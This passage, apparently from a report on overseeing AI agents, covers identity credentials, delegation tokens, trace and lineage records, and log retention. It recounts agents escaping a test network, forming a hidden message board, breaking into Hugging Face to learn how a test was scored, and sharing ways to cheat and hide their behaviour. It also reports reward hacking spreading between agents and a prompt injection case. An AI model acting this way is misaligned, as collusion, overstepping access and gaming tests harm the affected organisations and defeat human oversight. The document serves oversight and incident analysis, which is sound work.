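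Suppose that the 999 helpers in the Fermat run had all used one SPIFFE name, and that one of them had deleted another's proof files from the shared repository. The name in the credential would have proved that a helper did it, but not which one. The credential itself might not identify the helper either, because SPIRE's daemon keeps credentials ready for each registration entry, and two programs on the same machine that match the same entry would apparently receive the same credential.

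An operator could add an instance number to each name, as in the draft's example "service/payment/instance/1234". In SPIRE, each such name would need its own registration entry, with conditions that only one instance meets, such as a separate Unix user. This wouldn't work for subagents that run inside a single harness process, because they are all one program to the operating system. The services that receive the names would also need new rules. Rosomakho and Salowey advise against accepting every name with a given prefix unless a policy explicitly allows it, so a service that admits "service/payment" should not automatically admit "service/payment/instance/1234".

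A simpler option is to give the group one verified identity and have the harness add a session number to each request. But if the harness runs in the agent's own sandbox, as it did in the Fermat run, the agent might be able to send another helper's number. The log would then prove which group made the request but not which helper, because the number would be as easy to fake as Maria's name in the first example. A gateway outside the sandboxes could add the number instead, as long as it knows which connection comes from which machine.

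### Acting for a user

Workload identity shows which program made a request but not whom it was working for. Companies can add the user's identity with OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. Otsuka and colleagues describe an OAuth extension for agents, in which the agent sends its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server. The server returns a new token whose "sub" (subject) field names the user and whose "act" (actor) field names the agent. A service that receives this token can check both which agent is making the request and which user it is acting for.

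Many agents use a person's login instead. Their actions then look like the person's own in every later log, as Oswal and Cadeddu warned. The login also lets the agent do everything the person can, though the task might need only one folder. Microsoft also advises against the practice because agents can't complete sign-in checks designed for people, such as a second factor on a phone. Its software for spotting stolen accounts learns from human sign-ins, so agent traffic makes it worse at protecting both people and agents.

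Shared API keys, which are long passwords for software, are also common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 percent of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9 percent treat agents as having their own identities. A service that receives a shared key can't identify the agent that sent it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, it also can't distinguish the intended agent from an attacker who has taken over the agent's software.

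Suppose that Maria's assistant starts several helpers and one of them deletes a file. What the file service can verify depends on how the helper signed in:

| Sign-in method | What the service can verify |
|---|---|
| Maria's login | Someone or something used Maria's account |
| API key shared by a team | Someone or something used the team's key |
| Workload identity shared by the helpers | One of the helpers made the request |
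| Workload identity for each instance | This helper made the request, for an unknown user |
| Delegation token naming the assistant | The assistant acted for Maria |
| Delegation token naming the instance | This helper acted for Maria |

Only the last row answers both questions, and it requires the authorisation server to know each helper separately.

A delegation token also specifies what the agent may do, but usually in broad terms. In Surapani and colleagues' example, the permission "email.send" lets an agent send email to anyone. If Maria asks the assistant to send a report to one colleague, the same permission would let it send the report to a competitor. A newer extension to OAuth allows more detailed permissions, but someone still has to translate Maria's request into those permissions.

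Asking her to approve each action would be safer at first. An existing standard, CIBA, can send an approval request to her phone long after she has assigned the task and closed the session. But *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, predicts that users will face thousands of requests as agents multiply and will start approving them by reflex.

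Delegation is harder when the assistant passes work to a helper, which then uses another service. Each step should narrow the permissions, so that a helper asked to summarise a document can't edit it. One way to do this is with macaroons, which are tokens that an agent can restrict further before passing them on. If Maria's assistant can edit a folder all day, it could give the helper a version of its token that only allows reading one file for ten minutes. The final service has to interpret the restrictions, but Otsuka and colleagues report that services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. They also found no production-ready standard that lets every service in the chain trace the permission back to Maria.

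### Accounts for agents

Microsoft Entra Agent ID extends Entra, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, to AI agents. An administrator creates agent identities from a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent. In Microsoft's example, a company deploys a sales assistant separately for North America, South America and several types of customer. Each deployment has its own identity, but the administrator can disable all of them together. Each identity also has a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. When an agent works for a signed-in user, its tokens can name the user as subject and the agent as actor.

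Microsoft's agent identities have no passwords or keys of their own. The blueprint used to create them holds the credentials and obtains tokens for each one, so anyone who steals those credentials may be able to act as any of the agents. Microsoft therefore recommends separate blueprints for agents that don't share the same software environment, secrets and network. Its best-practice guide also advises using certificates or managed identities in production, since a managed identity has no stored secret to steal.

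By default, Microsoft recommends one identity for each "logical agent" rather than one for each running copy, because scaling is "a runtime concern, not an identity concern". Its design guide also claims that giving each copy a separate identity has no benefit for audits or accountability. This claim is reasonable for interchangeable web servers, but not for copies of an AI agent that may behave differently. For large numbers of short tasks, the guide recommends using session identifiers in the application to tell the tasks apart, but these are only as reliable as the software that writes them.

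Entra allows temporary identities. A lead agent can create one for a particular task, with permissions from the blueprint, and delete it afterwards. Microsoft warns that creating an identity takes an unpredictable amount of time, which matters more for a helper that runs for 40 seconds than for one that runs all day. According to Microsoft's FAQ, a request can also fail if it comes too soon after an object it depends on was created, and the software then has to retry. Some management platforms from other companies can create at most 250 identities per blueprint, so the 1,000 agents of the Fermat run would have needed four blueprints on such a platform.

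Giving agents separate identities doesn't automatically make their actions easy to pick out in the logs. Microsoft's planning guide lists distinct audit entries as an advantage of agent identities, but it also says that audit logs don't distinguish them from other identities by default. An agent's actions appear under "service principals", Microsoft's term for software accounts, or under users if the agent has its own user account. An investigator has to look up the identifiers to find out which entries came from agents. A company that deletes temporary identities after each task would be wise to save a record of what each identifier referred to.

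### Standards still in draft

There is no finished standard for the identity of AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its project on the subject in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked for comments by April 2 on questions that included how to audit agents and what new problems they cause compared with other software.

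Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session notice, says the concept paper received over 600 formal responses and mentions plans for a demonstration project. NIST has since published a summary of the comments. Its project page, now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the concept paper had "AI" instead of "SI"), invites feedback on a rolling basis.

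NIST staff have also started a series of blog posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing these systems. NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from attackers. The guidelines are more definite than the blog posts, but they cover tokens in general.

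The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is also still working on drafts. Rosomakho and Salowey's draft on naming workloads reached its fourth version in July 2026 and expires in January 2027 unless they update or replace it. Another draft, AIMS, deals with AI agents directly and combines SPIFFE, OAuth and proof-of-possession tokens. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April that the security section of AIMS still read "TODO Security". Without waiting for the final versions, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production for its agents.

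### What a valid credential leaves open

When someone forks an agent, the copy may include the agent's credential, so the original and the copy can both prove the same identity. Otsuka and colleagues note that people can copy model weights, containers and API keys without limit, and that no one can use cryptography to tell the copies apart unless the credential is tied to hardware.

A Trusted Platform Module is a chip that stores a private key and signs with it without releasing it. SPIRE can check the key when it identifies a machine, so a copy of the disk would fail the check on a machine with a different chip. This stops a copy on another machine from getting new credentials, though any bearer tokens it already has will work until they expire. The check identifies only the machine, so two copies of an agent on the same machine could both pass. An agent that moves to another machine for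 a good reason, such as a hardware failure, would fail until someone authorised the new machine.

The model may not be on the machine that SPIRE checks. In the Fermat run, the harness was in the sandbox while the model ran elsewhere, so a check of the sandbox would have shown nothing about the model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to include a fingerprint of the model's weights and software version in the agent's ID. Changing the model would then invalidate the ID, but exact copies of the model would have the same fingerprint.

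Even if a credential correctly identifies the model, program and machine, it doesn't show how the agent will behave. Suppose Maria's assistant proves its identity, opens a web page and finds hidden text telling it to forward her contracts to a stranger. If it obeys, its credential is still valid and the request may be within its permissions. Web servers can be hijacked too, but an attacker usually has to exploit a flaw in the program, whereas an agent can be hijacked through text it reads and acts on as part of its normal work.

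One remedy is to authorize each action separately. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the agent must request permission before each action, and the policy software can consider details such as the recipient of an email or the size of a payment. Surapani and colleagues suggest giving an agent a basic identity when it starts and granting permission for a particular action only when the agent needs it. In both designs, the policy software needs a reliable identity to determine whose rules apply.

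### Is a separate identity for every instance worth it?

Giving each agent instance its own identity lets operators trace every action to one instance, but it adds work to every start. Oswal and Cadeddu's design handles identity with a sidecar, an extra program that runs beside each workload. The agent also has to wait for approval before each action, and it can't act if the approval service fails. This overhead is small for an agent that works all day. For a thousand helpers that each run for less than a minute, setting up the identities could take a noticeable share of the total time.

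IDs also create privacy risks. Chan and colleagues warn that the times and details of an instance's activity could reveal who its user is, even if the ID contains no name. Websites could compare IDs to follow an assistant from one service to another, much as they use cookies to track people. The company that runs the agents may also keep a database that links IDs to user accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Rosomakho and Salowey warn that descriptive names may also reveal how the company has organised its systems.

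Short-lived IDs reduce the risk of tracking, because an ID that disappears after 40 seconds reveals little about a person's habits. But to trace a helper back to the agent that started it, an investigator needs links between their IDs, and anyone else who can see those links can use them for tracking. A company could give outside services only a random ID and keep the links in its own records, which it would open during an investigation. That would protect users from tracking by the services, but not by someone who obtained the records.

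Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents can do a lot of damage, such as by making large payments or contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. A company could apply the same principle to its own agents by letting those that only read public web pages share one identity and giving a separate identity to each instance that can move money or delete shared files.

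## Recording which agent started which, and what each did

When each instance has its own identity, a log can show which one deleted a file, but only if the log still exists when someone asks. Hardly anyone asks this about web servers, so the fourth premise of the comparison, that a member stops mattering once it is gone, holds for them.

The premise fails for any agent that can act outside its sandbox. After the agent shuts down, its emails are still in people's inboxes, its code may be running in a product, and its payments have left the account. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Shutting down the agents could not have removed those images. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, report that most were offline by the time of that statement, but OpenAI was still pressing hosting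 companies to remove the rest.

To clean up after an agent that no longer exists, an overseer needs to know what the agent did and what it started. Cloud engineers use a technique called tracing, which provides much of this information.

### Following one request through many programs

A tier's average response time can show that a shop's website is slow, but not why one particular order took nine seconds. The order may have passed through a web server, a stock database and a payment service, each on a different machine. A trace links the records of all these steps. The method became widely known through Dapper, a tracing system that Google engineers described in 2010. It works as follows:

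1. The first program to receive the order creates a random trace ID. It also opens a span, which is a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and an ID of its own.
2. When this program calls the payment service, it puts the trace ID and its current span ID in the header of the request.
3. The payment service opens its own span under the same trace ID and records the caller's span as the parent span.
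4. Each program sends its finished spans to a central store. The store groups them by trace ID and uses the parent IDs to rebuild the tree of calls.

If the payment span took eight of the nine seconds, the engineer knows to investigate the payment step. The spans are stored outside the machines that ran the work, so the engineer can read them even if those machines have disappeared.

For AI agents, the tree of spans can closely resemble the lineage. If Maria's assistant starts a helper and the helper pays a bill, the payment's span sits beneath the helper's, which sits beneath the assistant's. But this works only if every program along the way passes on the IDs. An agent that starts a helper by running a command may fail to pass them on, and the helper then appears at the top of a new trace with no parent.

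The chain can also break between sessions. The progress files in Carlini's compiler project connected one session to the next, but such files contain no span IDs unless someone adds them. If each session produced one trace, each loop would have left about 125 unconnected traces. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard, lets a span link to a span in another trace, but the harness needs the other span's IDs to create the link.

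### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents

Traces from different programs are easier to combine if the programs use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of such names, called semantic conventions, and has drafted some for AI agents. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes three operations that matter most to an overseer:

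- A "create_agent" span records the creation of an agent, usually on a remote service.
- An "invoke_agent" span records a call to an agent. It can describe an agent on another company's servers or one that runs inside the caller's own program.
- An "execute_tool" span records the use of a tool, such as a search or a payment.

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines the attributes that programs can attach to these spans, including the agent's ID, name (for example "Math Tutor") and version, and a conversation ID for the session or thread. It defines the agent ID only as "the unique identifier of the GenAI agent", so it is unclear whether 999 helpers with the same configuration would share one ID or each have their own. The conversation ID is probably the closer match to an agent instance.

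The conventions always require only the operation and the model's provider. The agent ID is required "if applicable", so a program can follow the conventions without recording which agent acted. The conventions also have no attribute for the parent agent, so an investigator has to work out the lineage from the parent spans, with the gaps described above. A subagent that starts inside a harness may have an invoke span but no create span, because the create span is mainly for remote services.

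The agent conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry marked them as "Development" and by mid-2026 had moved them to a separate repository. The old page now contains only OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved*, which points to the new location. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the new repository still had no official release on August 21.

OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing tracing tools to keep using the older attribute names by default, so that an update wouldn't break anything. Two programs in one company may therefore record the same fact under different names. For instance, the attribute for the model's provider used to be "gen_ai.system" and is now "gen_ai.provider.name", so an investigator who searched for only one of them would miss part of the log.

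### Which software ran, and who authorised it

TinyFish, an AI agent company, argues in its newsletter that OpenTelemetry wrote the conventions for developers looking for bugs. A developer can use the agent's ID, name and version to identify which software ran. An auditor would also want to know who authorised the agent, under what limits, and whether it stayed within them.

The tool attributes have the same gap. They can show what an agent sent to a payment tool and what came back, but no attribute records whether a policy allowed the payment or a person approved it. Programs can record how many tokens a task used, but the conventions have no standard way to show that a spending limit existed or was enforced.

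OpenTelemetry also doesn't record the content of messages by default. An investigator might learn that an agent used an email tool at 9:05, but not who received the email or what it said. The default is reasonable, since OpenTelemetry warns that chat histories are likely to contain personal information.

TinyFish is right about the gap, though it accepts that the conventions are useful for their original purpose. Companies can add their own attributes, and some of the missing evidence exists elsewhere. For example, a delegation token can identify both the user and the agent, so the trace only needs to include the token's serial number for an investigator to match it to the token.

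### A minimal lineage record

An overseer could fill the remaining gaps with a short record for each agent instance. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing logs with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and an identifier for the model or component. The design below adds the parent, meaning the agent that started the instance, and the other facts an overseer would need to trace a fault from one instance to the next. The design is inferred from those needs, since no finished standard for such a record exists.

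| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instance | A random ID that no other instance ever uses |
| Parent | The ID of the instance that requested the start, or "none" if a person did |
| Principal | The person or organisation, copied from the parent's record |
| Model and configuration | The exact version of each |
| Credential | The credential's serial number, never the secret itself |
| Start and end | Two times, with the end left blank until the instance stops |
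| Shared stores touched | Which store, whether the instance read or wrote, and when |

The software that starts an instance should write the record first, and should not start the instance if the write fails. Then even an instance that crashes after two seconds has a record, although the end time may be missing. If the record were written only at the end, an instance that was forcibly killed would have no record.

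An agent should not be able to edit its own record, so the software that writes the record has to run outside the agent's sandbox. The gateway in the Fermat run, for example, could have filled in the last field for all 1,000 agents. For subagents inside a single harness process, the overseer still depends on the harness's reports.

Missing parent links cause more trouble in deeper trees. If 1 percent of records lack a parent, an investigator can connect an instance to an ancestor three generations up about 97 percent of the time (0.99³), and to one ten generations up about 90 percent of the time. A missing link near the top also cuts off everything below it. If each record included the trace ID, the investigator could at least see that the orphaned instances belonged to the same task.

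### Finding the effects of a faulty agent

Suppose that on Monday morning Maria asks her assistant, A, to deal with the company's suppliers. A starts B to pay bills and C to reorder stock. B then starts D and E, and C starts F. All six shut down by 9:20.

On Thursday, a paper supplier complains that its bill is overdue. Someone checks and finds that B misread the bill and saved a wrong account number in the supplier file, which all the agents share. The table's last column comes from the log of tool calls, and the other columns come from the lineage records.

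| Instance | Parent | Running time | Use of the supplier file | Outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 9:00–9:20 | None | Told Maria that the bills were settled |
| B | A | 9:02–9:12 | Wrote at 9:07 | None |
| C | A | 9:03–9:18 | None | None |
| D | B | 9:05–9:06 | Read at 9:05 | Paid a cleaning company $600 |
| E | B | 9:09–9:10 | Read at 9:09 | Paid $4,200 to the wrong account |
| F | C | 9:14–9:15 | Read at 9:14 | Paid a $900 deposit to the wrong account |

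To list B's descendants, the investigator searches for records with B as the parent and finds D and E. A search for records with D or E as the parent finds nothing, so the list is complete. D paid out $600 and E paid out $4,200. D read the file two minutes before B changed it, so its payment probably went to the right account, but someone should check the instructions B gave D. E's payment went to the wrong account.

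This search misses the $900 deposit because F is not descended from B. The investigator can find F by looking for every instance that read the supplier file after 9:07. If any of those instances had written to another shared store, the investigator would also have to look for every instance that later read from that store.

The fault also affected what Maria heard. B told A that it had paid the bills, and A passed this on to her, so she had no reason to check until the supplier complained.

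By Thursday no agent is left to stop, but the company can still ask the bank to recall the two payments. It also has to correct the supplier file, or next month's agents, none of them descended from A or B, will pay the same wrong account.

Searching by shared store works well with six agents. But in the Fermat run, a list of every agent that read from the shared repository or database after a bad write might include nearly the whole team. Recording the specific file or database row would narrow the list but make the record much longer.

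### What sampling leaves out

Storing every trace from a busy website can be expensive, so engineers often keep only a random sample, such as 1 percent. The first program to receive a request usually makes the choice and records it in a flag in the request's header. The other programs read the flag to determine whether to record their spans, so the store keeps either the whole trace or none of it.

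Sampling works for faults that recur. If a bug affects 500 requests, a 1 percent sample will contain about five of them and has an over 99 percent chance of containing at least one. But the same sample has only a 1 percent chance of keeping the trace of an agent that deletes a customer database once.

The odds are much worse when several separate traces record parts of one event. Suppose that three agents, each with its own trace, each contribute one step to a leak of customer data. If the sampler chooses independently for each trace, the chance of keeping all three is:

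0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

The chance of keeping all three is one in a million, and the chance of keeping at least one is about 3 percent. Anything that is kept will almost always be a fragment that may look harmless.

Another method is to wait until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. Engineers typically keep traces with errors or long delays, because they need those for debugging. That rule would not have saved the trace of E's payment, which went through quickly and without an error. The rule would have to depend on the kind of action, and keep every trace that includes, say, a payment, a deletion or an email to someone outside the company. The method also requires holding all the spans until the task ends, which may take days for an agent.

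For agent creation, OpenTelemetry lists five attributes that programs should supply at the start of a span because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the provider, the model, and the server's address and port. None of them indicates whether the agent is about to do something harmful, so an overseer should exempt lineage records, tool calls, and file edits from sampling.

### What investigators need besides lineage

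The lineage record shows where a fault could have spread, but not why B misread the bill. Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of possible cause, and an incident often involves all three. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures in handling the task, such as overlooking an important line in a document.

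To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues say that investigators need three kinds of information:

- Activity logs contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. For B, they would include the bill as the model received it, the model's written reasoning, and the text it saved to the supplier file. If the account number was already wrong when the bill reached the model, the fault was probably in the software that converted the document to text.
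- System documentation and access cover the exact version of the model and other software, a history of changes, and settings such as the random seed. Investigators may also need to run the same version again to see whether it repeats the mistake.
- Tool information includes what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, what errors occurred, and what state the tool was in before and after. For a shopping site, the state would include the contents of the cart.

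Written reasoning can be very useful, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Activity logs can also have gaps. For example, a log made up of screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

Their main example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices did not explain in detail why the assistant obeyed. Ezell and colleagues would want to see the email, the intermediate prompts, the assistant's reasoning and outputs, and the changes Microsoft made to its defences. Without these, outsiders can't tell whether the fix dealt with the cause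 or only with that particular email.

Public incident databases usually lack this material because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. Developers have more of it but, as Ezell and colleagues note, have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

Short-lived agents make these requirements harder to meet. A tool's state disappears with the sandbox unless something saves it first, and no one can predict which of a thousand sandboxes an investigator will ask about. Rerunning an agent also requires its model, which the developer may have retired, and the contents of the shared stores as they were when it first ran.

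### How long to keep the records

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. As an example, they cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They also recommend keeping logs longer from the start in risky settings, such as when an agent can make purchases.

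An extension helps only if someone notices the problem before the first period ends. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without permission during training and testing. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, at least six weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing a Guardian story, reports that OpenAI found another June case, involving a New South Wales government website, on September 29. That was at least 91 days after the event. If logs were kept for only 30 days, those for both cases would have been gone by the time OpenAI found the activity.

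Keeping everything for years would be expensive and would create a large store of private data. Lineage records are much smaller than full logs. At one kilobyte each, the records of a million instances a day would take up about 365 gigabytes a year, which is small for a company of that size. The company could keep these records and a list of outside actions for several years, and delete most of the prompts and documents after a few months. An investigator who started after the deletion could still find out which payments to check, though perhaps not why the agent made them.

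Lineage records carry the same privacy risk as IDs, even without any message text. To reduce it, the principal field could hold a random number instead of Maria's name, and a separate, better protected table could link the two. If the company deleted her row, the lineage would remain intact but nobody could use it to identify her. For incident reports to outsiders, Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators.

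Some customers pay for the developer to store none of their data unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a thorough investigation impossible, and suggest limiting which customers qualify for this arrangement. In principle, these customers could keep the lineage records themselves.

### OpenAI's search of its old logs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped their test network and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a test. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found evidence of other incidents. Seetharaman and colleagues reported for Reuters on September 25 that the company was still searching its internal logs and expected the review to take months. One person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number was still rising.

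The logs amount to about 50 petabytes. OpenAI estimated that if they were all plain text, one person would need 66 million years to read them. According to Zahn, the company instead uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, which costs more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, three rounds of AI review narrow the results, and human investigators then look at each remaining case. By September 26, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations, although it said a notification didn't necessarily mean a system had been compromised.

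A lineage record could have shortened the work after each discovery, since investigators could go straight from one misbehaving agent to related agents. It would not have revealed the first incident, because it does not show whether an action was acceptable. A separate list of outside actions would also have helped with the broad search. OpenAI was looking for cases in which agents changed websites or used credentials such as passwords, and software can record these events as they happen. Whether OpenAI already had such records is not public.

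Seetharaman and colleagues report that outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents, even though OpenAI had the logs, and that in several cases the company had missed the agents' actions for months. One group found that agents had taken over a mostly defunct German wiki to share ways of cheating on tasks and hiding their behaviour.

The investigation had limits besides the volume of data. Two people familiar with it told Reuters that it was unusually compartmentalised and that company lawyers had shaped it. Reuters had earlier reported that lawyers discouraged investigators from widening the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, a claim OpenAI denies. The sources are unnamed, but their accounts fit Ezell and colleagues' concern about leaving incident analysis entirely to developers.

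Anthropic's search of its own records had a clearer scope. According to The Next Web, its disclosures came from an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs. A count of runs is more informative than a number of petabytes because outsiders can use it to calculate the rate of incidents found.

Checking agents while they work would reduce the need for such searches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI expects its new monitoring to increase compute costs by about 20 percent. If the monitored work costs $2.5 million a day, monitoring would add about $500,000, the same as the daily cost of searching the old logs. The search will eventually end while the monitoring continues, so monitoring may well cost more in total. But monitoring can catch an agent before it sends the payment, whereas a search months later can only show where the money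 went.

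## When separately run agents act together

In the supplier example, F repeated B's mistake without interacting with B, because both used the same file. F and B had a common ancestor and worked on the same errand, but a shared store can also connect agents with different parents and tasks. If those agents start to cooperate, they form a group that isn't identified in any tier label or lineage record. The first premise of the cloud comparison, that someone declares the logical unit in advance, then no longer holds. The clearest case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

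### A group of 1,200 agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container. Agents could install software from an internal package server, which many workloads accessed with the same credential. Because the agents shared this server, one could leave a note there and another could read it.

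The first such message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main week of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents got past their isolation, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

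An operator's usual labels would not have distinguished this group from other agents. About 95 percent of its members ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the same test, and most never joined. The members had many different tasks and had not started one another. They shared a principal with everything else OpenAI was running.

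Many members were working on tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Labeling tasks "probably impossible" would therefore have been a better guide to which agents might join than their model or configuration.

The group also outlasted its members, as a cloud tier does, although no operator had created it. On 9 July, a new agent found the board and saw that the agent that had set it up was working on the same task. The new agent had a much larger budget, so the older one posted its notes and handed over its research. The new agent went on to send hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model reused material that earlier agents had left on the server.

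### What the responders saw

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity several times before they understood it.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run and the board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
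| 5 July | An alert after the package server failed, then signs that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence that connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |

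OpenAI disclosed the connection on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes the May and June observations among the warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice of 27 June. It says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a break-in at one server, so staff blocked the weakness they had found and removed the shared credential from new workloads. The new server started empty, which erased the board. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up another board.

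In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research funder, writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. Anderson relied on what OpenAI had said before its technical report came out. That report describes something worse, because two sets of staff had seen the board by the time it was cleared and the people in charge of the response still didn't know about it.

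The attack reached Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. Responders discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

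Each alert concerned something that already had a name, such as a test run, a server or a set of accounts. This may be partly why nobody connected the alerts. A responder could close the server case once the server was fixed, but no case covered the agents as a group.

### What other records might have shown

OpenAI has not published a full list of what it was logging, so we can only infer how other kinds of record would have performed.

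Metrics from the agents' own machines would probably have revealed little, because a container is busy whether its agent is working on a very hard problem or helping other agents with theirs. Metrics from the package server were more useful, because the agents' heavy use made it fail and set off the alert of 5 July. They showed that something was overloading the server, but not that the agents responsible were working together.

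Lineage records could have been misleading. The testing software started the agents, so the records would have shown either no parent or the same parent for tens of thousands of agents. A search for descendants of the agent that set up the board would have found its own subagents, if it had any, but none of the hundreds of agents that joined later. The assignments on the board formed a second tree showing which agents gave work to which others, and lineage records have no field for that.

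A log of reads and writes to the package server comes closest to what was needed. Agents had good reason to read packages from the server but little reason to leave text there for others. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents on the main board in its first three hours. A log that linked each writer to its readers could have shown a group forming about two days before the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began. Because the agents shared a credential, though, telling them apart would have required some other identifier, such as the container each request came from.

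METR in effect built such a record afterwards by tracing messages back to the agents that wrote and read them, but the work was slow and expensive. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model access, mostly to have AI agents read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Those AI readers made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. The transcripts also had gaps, partly because containers had been reset, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board.

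Agents chose their own names on the board, and METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. With fuller data, it concluded that most did. But one agent admitted to accidentally posting under another's name, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. A server access log would not have depended on the names.

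An overseer's logs don't cover a data store that the overseer doesn't know about. Anderson describes a case at the UK's AI Security Institute in which instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. METR also found that a small share of the OpenAI agents' communication went through other places, including outside services.

### How cheating spreads through a file

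The agents at OpenAI asked each other for help and gave each other orders. Agents can also influence each other without conversing. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade trying to get around the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file listing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually with the label "accepted" or "rejected".

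Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Of the agents whose file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose file contained only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated.

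For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat in every round and 64 others to submit honest work. No submission carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

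The comparison between neighbours doesn't prove copying on its own, since agents close to each other might cheat for some other reason. The smaller experiments make copying a much more likely explanation, because Vaid changed only the file's contents.

A lineage record would show none of this. A log of reads would list the agents that had opened a file containing a cheat, so an overseer could check those first. The log could also help the overseer decide when to warn other agents. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 20 percent when the cheat had no label, but 82 percent still cheated after the same warning when the file said the cheat had been accepted. An overseer should therefore warn the other agents before the system approves the work.

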